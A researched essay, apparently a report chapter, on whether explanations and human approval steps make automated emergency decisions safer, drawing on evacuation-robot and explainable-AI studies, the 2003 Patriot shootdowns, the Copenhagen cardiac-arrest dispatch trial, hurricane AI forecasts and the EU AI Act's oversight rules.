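If the dam system chooses the evacuation route with a readable decision tree, its message can include the real reason for the choice: "Leave now by the north road. The south bridge will flood." City officials might hope that more people will leave, because an order with a reason sounds less arbitrary. They might also hope that people will get better at telling a good order from a bad one, so that fewer go if the system ever sends them towards the water. Either result can happen without the other, as these invented figures show.

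| | Follow a right order | Follow a wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 60% | 60% |
| A reason that only persuades | 80% | 80% |
| A reason that helps people judge | 80% | 40% |

An experiment that tests only correct orders can't distinguish the last two rows. The two robot experiments below can't either, which limits what they show about explanations in an emergency.

### Reasons for following a robot

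In a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies". That last reason is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no relevant information. When the favour was larger, the placebic explanation worked no better than the bare request. Only 24% agreed in either case, compared with 42% when the person claimed to be in a rush. Leaving a city is a large favour, so even the original experiment gives little reason to expect that a placebic explanation would persuade people to evacuate.

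Nayyar and colleagues modelled a robot's messages on Langer's wording. They recruited 240 people online, 60 for each of four messages, and dropped two people because of technical problems. They reused the set-up from Nayyar and Wagner's earlier experiment in which the robot had already made an error and a crowd ran towards the other exit. This time the robot displayed a message that began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". The figure for a silent robot comes from the earlier experiment.

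| How the message continued | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| No reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

People were clearly more likely to follow the robot when it claimed to know the closest exit than when it said nothing. In a second experiment with new participants, 42% followed the robot after almost the same message, which makes the result more believable. Even so, slightly more people in the first experiment followed the crowd than followed the robot.

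The evidence for the uninformative messages is much weaker, although the paper's abstract states that explanations increase following "even if these messages are uninformative". Neither the bare request nor the placebic reason did significantly better than silence, as the paper acknowledges in its conclusion. Seven people followed the silent robot and 15 followed the one that gave the placebic reason, out of about 60 in each group, but the two groups took part in different experiments. A fairer test compares the placebic reason with the bare request, since both robots displayed a message. In that comparison, two more people followed the robot that gave the reason "because I am a robot".

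Nayyar and colleagues also compared all ten pairs of conditions, and accepted a difference as real if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With ten comparisons, a threshold of 0.5% is safer, and only the difference between the silence and closest-exit conditions meets it. So the content of the message probably mattered as well as its presence.

The second experiment, with 116 people, compared the short message about the closest exit with a long one. The long message added that an emergency had occurred elsewhere in the building, that people were leaving, and that the robot had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. People who saw the long message were no more likely to follow the robot (39%, against 42% for the short message), and their evacuation took 7.47 seconds longer. The statistics for this delay contain a mistake, because the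 paper reports a p-value of 0.004 but its test result corresponds to about 0.05. A delay is plausible, since people have to read the text, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were again unreliable. In the experiment with four messages, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up in the corridor it led to.

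None of this shows whether people can reject bad advice, because the robot never gave any. Both exits were the same distance away, so following the robot was no better or worse than following the crowd. The most persuasive message implied that the robot's exit was closer, which was false, but participants couldn't check because they could see neither exit. To find out whether a reason helps people judge advice, researchers would need to have the robot lead participants to a blocked exit. Nayyar and colleagues warn that empty or incorrect explanations might still influence people, and they predict that placebic reasons would be more powerful in a real evacuation. The pandemic postponed the physical experiments they had planned.

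### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Explanations don't always make a machine more convincing. Winikoff ran an online user study to accompany his method for extracting reasons from a program. Participants read three scenarios about each of two systems, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue. Some saw a full explanation of what the system did, some a contrastive one, and some none. Of 161 responses, Winikoff discarded 30 because the person had failed at least one attention check and 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

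Participants who saw contrastive explanations trusted both the pancake robot and the drone more than those who saw full explanations. On a five-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Either way, both were lower than the medians for no explanation, which were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone.

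Neither kind of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but the drop was not statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

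One of those scenarios involved a drone that had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but had a low battery, so it flew towards a charging station. Most readers could probably work out why. The full explanation mentioned the battery, then added that the drone had a goal of supporting rescue operations, was not at the charging station and had received no new requests. Winikoff suspects that explanations can lower confidence when they are too long or complex. The last reason may also have puzzled people, because they had just read that the drone had accepted a request.

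When Winikoff later showed all participants both kinds of explanation, they preferred the full version in exactly these two scenarios. An emergency office that asked residents which message they liked better could therefore choose the one that leaves them less confident. Winikoff also cites a 2019 study by Kaptein and colleagues, in which explanations made users of a health app for children with diabetes less likely to follow its recommendations.

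*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) appears to conflict with Winikoff's findings. It reports that people checking software with an AI's help gave the AI higher trust ratings when it provided full explanations than when it provided none. This may be partly because each participant in the code-review study tried every version and could notice when the explanation was missing, whereas Winikoff's participants without explanations had no reason to expect one. People who receive a single evacuation order also have no reason to expect an explanation, unless earlier alerts have taught them to.

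Both studies measured what people thought of a system, which may differ from what they would do, as in the experiments on evacuation robots. Winikoff's systems also behaved sensibly in every scenario, so participants were wrong to lose confidence in them. The same loss of confidence would have been useful if the drone had abandoned the rescuer for no good reason.

### Following wrong advice

Outside emergencies, researchers have directly tested whether explanations help people reject an AI's mistakes. In an influential early test, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer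 whether or not it was right, as in the second row of the invented table. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same danger as the "white box paradox", in which making a system more transparent can lead people to accept its bad advice.

The broadest recent evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI). Across 7,706 participants, people who received AI advice with an explanation made slightly more accurate choices than people who received the advice alone. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, so a typical person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of those without one. When Haag left out the experiments with a high risk of bias, the difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. People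 who received explained advice did better than people who received no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

Even the small gain in accuracy doesn't show that people became better at spotting errors. Suppose the advice is right a fraction a of the time, and an explanation makes people d percentage points more likely to follow it, right or wrong. In a choice between two answers, they gain a × d from the extra right advice they follow and lose (1 − a) × d from the extra wrong advice. Accuracy changes by

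d × (2a − 1)

If the advice is right 80% of the time and people become 10 points more likely to follow it, accuracy rises by 6 points even if nobody's judgement has improved. If the advice is right only half the time, as with the dam detector's alarms, the same increase does not change accuracy. Researchers therefore have to count people's responses to right and wrong advice separately.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers altered some of the data to make the AI err, then counted how often participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and from a right answer to its wrong one.

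People who found the system more transparent made both kinds of switch more often, and the two associations were almost equal (0.174 and 0.173 in the researchers' model). The second figure, for harmful switches, combines two opposing effects. Transparency by itself was associated with fewer harmful switches. But people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches.

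The experiment only partly supports this account of how an honest explanation could backfire, though the account is plausible. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but measured perceived transparency in a survey after the twelve tasks, so people who had followed the AI may have described it as transparent to justify doing so. The explanations also raised perceived transparency by only 0.192. Multiplying that by 0.173 implies that they increased harmful switches by about 0.03, so the explanations themselves may have changed very little. More than half the participants never made a harmful switch.

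A wrong answer can also come with a deliberately persuasive explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave each of 205 people 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers used a language model to write explanations that varied in the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

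In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, right answers scored 4.59 on average and wrong ones 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants drew on their own knowledge, right answers scored 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. People with less formal education were among the most vulnerable, and wrong answers were rated much higher on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. Persuasive explanations therefore seem most dangerous for novices, who have little else to judge by. The combinations of explanation features that earned wrong answers the highest ratings usually included a neutral tone, and the top two cited sources or statistics.

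Participants in this study rated their trust but did not have to act on it. Because every answer came with supporting text, the results don't show how much an explanation adds to a bare answer, only how easily people can mistake a false reason for a true one. Few residents know enough about dams to question a calm message that cites a pressure reading.

Many people may not read explanations closely enough to find a mistake. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did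 not follow the instruction.

That 87% probably exaggerates the problem, because it comes from the easiest question in the set. The AI had agreed with every participant's first choice on that question, so nobody needed help with it. Overall, the AI's suggestions evidently helped participants, even if its reasons didn't always. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, close to the 73% that the researchers had set for the AI.

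### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they could gain by doing so. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they followed its mistakes depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check, and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced this overreliance when tracing the AI's route took much less effort than solving the maze.

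A simple version of their argument resembles the cost-loss rule for evacuating. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, G the gain from catching the error and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

e × G > k

This would explain much of the behaviour that disappointed Spillner and colleagues. When the AI agreed with a participant's first choice, e was low, and the participant spent only about half as long on the final decision. The same reasoning explains why two honest explanations could affect a duty officer at the dam very differently. If the system reports that the forecast depended on a combination of forty readings, k may be an hour's work, but if it reports that one gauge shows three times the pressure of the gauge beside it, he can send someone to look.

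In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested people who could easily check an AI's verdicts. The 208 participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict on a claim, such as one about the energy that windmills produce, or do more research. The AI was right on four of the eight claims. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

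| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

People in every group were much better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, but the explanations made no significant difference to how often they used either kind. This is a better result than Bansal and colleagues obtained, because the explanations did no measurable harm, but they did not help people judge the verdicts either.

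Warren and colleagues credit the documents. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Easy access probably encourages checking, but the experiment can't show that it improved people's decisions, because every group had it. Explanations also seemed to replace some of the checking. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. If the explanations had summarised the evidence less accurately, this reduced checking could have led to worse decisions.

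In place of an explanation, the group without one saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. They still reported using the "AI explanation" in about a third of their decisions. This is weak evidence of a placebo effect, since they may have meant the percentage, but it is a reason not to judge an explanation by asking people whether they used it.

### Adding a reason to the evacuation order

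A reason that makes everyone more likely to comply, whether or not the order is right for them, can still save lives, depending on who receives it. In the earlier calculation, the flood threatened 5,000 people below the railway line, and about half the alarms were true. Each of those people is 99 units better off on average by leaving, because they have an expected loss of 100 units if they stay and lose 1 unit if they evacuate. The other 495,000 people each lose 1 unit if they leave.

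Suppose a persuasive reason makes everyone in the city 20 percentage points more likely to leave. Another 1,000 people leave the flood zone, which reduces the total loss by 99,000 units. But another 99,000 people leave places that will stay dry, which increases the loss by the same amount, so there is no net benefit. If the message went only to the 5,000 people in the flood zone, the same increase in compliance would reduce the loss by 99,000 units. A citywide message could achieve much the same by naming the area at risk, because people know where they live and can easily check whether they are in it.

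The reason for the route is harder to check. "The south bridge will flood" is a prediction, so a resident who sees a dry bridge can't tell whether the prediction is wrong or the flood just hasn't happened yet. If the bridge is already under water, the message should include that, because people nearby can check it and tell others if it is false. The duty officer can check more if the system also shows him the readings behind the prediction.

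People without an alternative may follow the order whether or not they get a reason. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that describe how the inputs would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. One version gave a single value and another gave a range, such as any pressure below the level at which the dam system would order an evacuation. When people could see all the information about the case, the range made them significantly more likely to follow the AI than no explanation did, but the single value did not. When the researchers hid important facts, people in every group followed the AI most of the time, at similar rates. The original dam message, without the sentence about the bridge, leaves out nearly everything, so residents may behave similarly, though they have much more to lose from following bad advice than participants in an experiment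 do.

Nayyar and colleagues tested their messages only when a crowd was running the other way, so participants could follow the crowd instead. At the dam, giving a reason may therefore matter most once people see their neighbours driving south. The bridge would then be the most useful reason to give, because it explains why the neighbours are wrong.

The 7.47 seconds lost to the long robot message are a large part of a 40-second countdown like the one in the earlier experiment, but they would hardly matter to a city with two hours to evacuate. Experiments by Bean and colleagues suggest that longer phone alerts may even save time by reducing milling. The robot's long message was less useful because much of it repeated what participants could already see.

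All these experiments put people in much less danger than a flood would, and most let them practise on a series of similar decisions, so they can't show how many more residents would leave if the message mentioned the bridge. Emergency offices could learn more from their own drills, but most would be tempted to count only how many people follow the order. By that measure, a false reason that sounds expert could score as well as a true one. Simulated drills should therefore include some wrong orders, such as one that sends people onto a flooded road, and the offices should count how many people notice.

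## Whether a human can check the decision in time

Suppose the city adds a safeguard to the dam system that holds each evacuation order on the duty officer's screen for two minutes so that he can stop it. Officials could then truthfully say that a human approves every order. In Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026), the director of the United Arab Emirates' National Operations Center made a similar claim about missile and drone attacks. He said that people made the decisions, though his teams often had 90 seconds to act.

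Requiring an officer to approve each order protects people only if the officer might reject an order for a good reason. An officer who approves every order isn't checking them, and neither is one who stops every tenth order at random.

### Four things a check needs

A check of this kind has four requirements:

- Independent evidence, meaning something that bears on the decision and doesn't come from the system. If the officer sees only the system's own forecast, he can do little more than agree with it.
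- Competence. He has to know what the evidence means, and what his own buttons do.
- Enough time to look at the evidence and act on it.
- The power to stop the system, including permission from his superiors to use it.

Fast emergencies usually remove at least one of the conditions a person needs to check an automated decision. When this happens, human approval adds little safety, even if it increases public confidence.

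Most of this argument follows from the definition, although the first requirement is slightly too strict. An officer who already knows that a road closed last year needs no new evidence to reject an order to leave by it. The claim that fast emergencies usually leave a requirement unmet is empirical and could be wrong, and the best-documented test of it comes from a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns

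The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those its software classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

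The crew had about one minute to decide and very little independent evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the query, but it had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The crew's battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

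The operators could have held fire, and the inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In that sense they had time to check the decision by waiting, but waiting would have been a strange choice for people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

Commanders responded by adding a human step. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes the result in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody took a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, a launcher fired once it was ready, and the missile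 destroyed a US Navy F-18. The officer had the power to stop the system, but he either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do.

This is strong evidence that adding an approval step can fail, though Hawley's account is one expert's recollection and he had warned the Army about automatic mode years earlier. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same war. It found the operating procedure "largely automatic" and recommended more oversight and control by operators. An Army briefing had already urged units to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

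The board also reported that the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, almost certainly with success each time. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,600 for a missile, false targets would have been as common as real ones. A crew who knew those odds would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, even without understanding the software.

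More human control also had a drawback. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, so in his view the rule removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

### Advice in a hurry

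Patriot crews worked under several handicaps at once, so nobody can tell from the shootdowns alone how much time pressure mattered. Researchers can vary time alone in an experiment, but the participants aren't in danger.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants made pathology judgements with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first answer towards the AI's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. For example, if someone first estimated 20% and the AI suggested 70%, their final estimate would be about 47% under time pressure instead of 44%. This shift is small, and it isn't a mistake if the advice is good.

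*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports results separately for cases where the automated system was wrong. Participants decided whether faces matched, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. The system's mistakes reduced their accuracy by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. The differences between these figures were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level. Even when they had more time, most people failed to correct the system.

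Hurry may sometimes make people less likely to switch to the AI's answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's when they had longer to think. Perhaps people in a hurry keep any answer they already have, and take the AI's if they have none. That would explain why *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that hurried people responded faster, with similar accuracy, if they saw the advice before forming their own view. But the same experiments found a marginal rise in overreliance on advice that came afterwards, which doesn't fit this explanation so well.

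High stakes don't reliably make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer but tended to defer to wrong advice more often. Across the experiment, people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, but worse at accepting advice that was right. More time seems to make people rely less on advice, which only partly improves their judgment.

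Expertise helps people catch wrong suggestions, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Both groups could read mammograms and had the images in front of them, but they still rated more than half incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

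One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the advice only if it contradicted their own judgement. They kept 83.85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but also 40.83% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Overall, they did no better than people who saw the advice in the usual way. A dam officer can't decide first in the same way, because the officer learns the system's conclusion from the alarm, but the city could have a second officer read the gauges without seeing the forecast.

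### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

Emergency dispatchers are a better test of competence and authority, because they are trained, are in charge of the call and can question the caller. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical services between September 2018 and December 2019. A machine-learned model analysed calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the computer randomly assigned the call either to show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or to have the alert recorded but not shown.

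The model could have helped, since it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. The table shows what happened in the 654 calls the researchers analysed, all of which involved real arrests that the model had detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
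| Average time to recognise it | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model typically raised its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, but dispatchers did not use that time. If they had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests.

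The trial is weaker evidence than it seems that professionals ignored a good machine, though many people cite it for this. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, based on the trial's figures.

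Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, since about 82% of the alerts were false. The researchers excluded those calls from the main analysis, so the comparison can't show whether people were good at rejecting false alerts, which is half of a meaningful check. They estimated that following every alert, true or false, would have added 1,519 full emergency responses to about 56,000, an increase of 2.7%, and that 54 more arrests would have been recognised.

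Later work has focused on the alert's lack of explanation. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped run the trial, note in *To explain or not to explain?* that the alert didn't show which words had triggered it or how confident the model was. They argue that dispatchers could therefore only comply or refuse, and that such a tool doesn't really support a decision. If the display had highlighted the caller's words "he's making a snoring noise", a dispatcher might have realised that the patient wasn't breathing normally.

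The argument is sensible, but it leaves out a check included in their own description. The protocol told dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the model. However, the caller may get the answer wrong. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, report that the arrests the Copenhagen model missed often involved a language barrier or a caller who said that the patient was breathing normally. The same caller could also mislead the dispatcher.

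Nobody knows whether an explanation would have changed the result. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that no study has investigated why dispatchers didn't follow the alerts. A missing explanation, poor training and the false alarms are all plausible reasons. By August 2026, Lee and colleagues had found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch. In that trial, risk scores helped dispatchers put patients in the right order when resources were short (68.3% correct, against 62.5% without the scores), but Lee and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high.

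The Copenhagen dispatchers probably met all four requirements to some degree, even in an emergency where survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR. So a human can sometimes check a decision even in a fast emergency. But the trial didn't clearly show that dispatchers did better with the machine than without it, and a stricter reader could say that the human check removed most of the machine's advantage.

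### When a veto does harm

A check can be meaningful and still make people less safe, because someone who can stop a wrong order can also stop a right one. Let h be the share of wrong orders that the officer stops, and f the share of right orders that he stops by mistake. If a fraction r of orders are right, his veto reduces harm only if

h × (1 − r) × cost of a wrong order > f × r × cost of stopping a right one

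In the earlier dam calculation, half the alarms were true, and leaving did each person 1 unit of harm while being caught by the flood did 200. Suppose the order goes only to the 5,000 people in the flood zone and they all obey. Stopping a wrong order then spares each of them 1 unit of harm, while stopping a right one adds 199. The officer's veto therefore helps only if the share of wrong orders he stops (h) is more than 199 times the share of right orders he stops (f). Even if he caught every false alarm, he would do more harm than good if he also stopped 1 in every 150 true ones.

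If the order goes to the whole city, obeying a false alarm causes 500,000 units of harm. When the flood is real, obeying the order also causes 500,000 units, but stopping it causes a million, because the water catches 5,000 people. Either mistake therefore adds 500,000 units, so the veto helps whenever h is greater than f, and an officer whose judgement is only slightly better than random would be useful.

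Human approval is thus most valuable when the automated action is itself very harmful, as with a missile launch, and least valuable when the action is cheap. Nobody should ask a train driver to approve BART's automatic slowing before it starts. This result is less pessimistic than the four-requirement argument about some decisions and more pessimistic about others, and it doesn't depend on how fast the emergency is. (It leaves out the cost of the delay, which counts against checking.)

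### Storms leave more time

The argument applies much less to hazards that develop over hours or days. A forecaster watching a river rise can check the model against each upstream gauge as the flood passes it. Hurricane forecasters can compare several models, satellite images and aircraft measurements before the next advisory is due.

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using experimental forecasts from Google DeepMind. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica that October, about 40 of the AI model's 50 runs showed the storm reaching Category 5, the highest strength. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, reported this in his public discussion but said he wasn't ready to forecast that intensity because the storm's track was uncertain. He predicted a Category 4 storm instead. Melissa did reach Category 5 and struck Jamaica at that strength, so the AI was right and the human check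 made the forecast slightly worse. One storm isn't enough to tell whether such caution improves forecasts. The check was still meaningful because Papin had other evidence, knew how to weigh it and could publish a different forecast.

Forecasters test the models mainly by checking their past forecasts. After each storm, the center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. A preliminary analysis of the 2025 Atlantic season by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami put the DeepMind model's average error at about 165 nautical miles five days ahead, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model. In December 2025 the center's parent agency, NOAA, put its own AI weather models into regular use. It reported that the main one improved forecasts of tropical storms' paths but was worse at forecasting their intensity. A forecaster in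 the 2026 season could therefore know when to discount the model without knowing how it worked.

Dam failures are too rare for this kind of score. An operator may never see a true alarm in his career, so the city would have to rely on simulations or records from many other dams.

Emergency managers in American workshops also wanted AI to supplement human judgement, not replace it, according to *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). This is practical for a hurricane, when people have time to check the AI's advice, but requiring human review of an earthquake alert that arrives a few seconds before the shaking would effectively disable the system.

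### Better displays

Operators with little time could check more if the system showed its reasoning clearly. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 30 people who directed simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software proposed two plans and recommended one, sometimes wrongly. The simplest display showed only the basic plans, a fuller one added the reasons for them, and the fullest also included the likely outcomes and how uncertain they were. With fuller displays, participants were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and they didn't take longer or report a heavier workload.

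Explanations should ideally produce this pattern, but few of the experiments on members of the public found it. A later systematic review of 17 studies, by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, also found promising effects on operators' awareness and performance, generally without extra mental workload. The studies used simulations, and the information displayed varied a good deal between them.

Persuasive explanations have worked less well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more often when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive explanations made them much slower. Mercado's displays probably worked better because they gave operators facts about the mission to compare with the goal, rather than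 just more text to read.

An operator who can't see the evidence might still listen to both sides. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about a story they hadn't read, after two language models that had read it argued for opposite answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the models could quote the story, and a program confirmed for the judges that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that neither side could fake. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and found that debate worked better than a single adviser. When the judge already had all the information, though, debate had no consistent advantage over answering alone. Nobody has shown that a debate would fit into two minutes. A display that shows the reason for the alarm beside the strongest reason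 to doubt it might give a duty officer some of the benefit.

### Checking before the emergency

Officials can also do much of the checking before an emergency. They can take weeks to find evidence and consult experts before approving the rule the system will follow, including the threshold that triggers an order, and they can refuse to switch the system on. Aviation authorities rely on this kind of prior approval when they tell pilots to obey collision-avoidance orders at once.

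The British inquiry into the Tornado case found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. Before the war, a reviewer could have asked how many friendly aircraft would match those criteria as they came in to land, a question the crew couldn't have answered in one minute.

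In *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management* (Eos, 2024), Monique Kuglitsch and colleagues recommend telling users of a warning system what threshold triggers a warning and how much uncertainty is tolerable. For the dam, the city could run the system on twenty years of old gauge readings and count the false alarms. It could also test whether the system switches to another road when the north road floods.

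Approving a rule doesn't verify any particular order. It can't account for a gauge that broke this morning or a road the city has since closed for repairs, and it works badly for situations nobody thought to test. Hawley describes the same weakness in rote training, where operators who have practised only the expected cases struggle with the others. Checking beforehand therefore reduces the operator's job to noticing whether today's conditions differ from those the officials assumed.

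### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
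- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which must bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Competence and power are therefore explicit requirements. Time and independent evidence are not, though one could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without them. The Act also doesn't require a human to approve each decision. A system that sends warnings by itself could comply if someone can monitor and stop it, and a developer could probably satisfy the wording with a stop button that nobody would have time to press. How strictly regulators will read "effectively" is still uncertain. (The Act's right to an explanation is separate and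 applies after a decision.)

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, firefighters or ambulances, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The Copenhagen model would very likely qualify. The list also includes safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Public evacuation warnings aren't on the list, so the dam system's status is unclear. The system may count as a safety component if the dam supplies drinking water or power, but it might fall outside the list if the dam only controls floods. Patriot is certainly not covered, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

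These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European city that wants meaningful oversight of a warning system has to arrange it without relying on Article 14.

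### Two minutes at the dam

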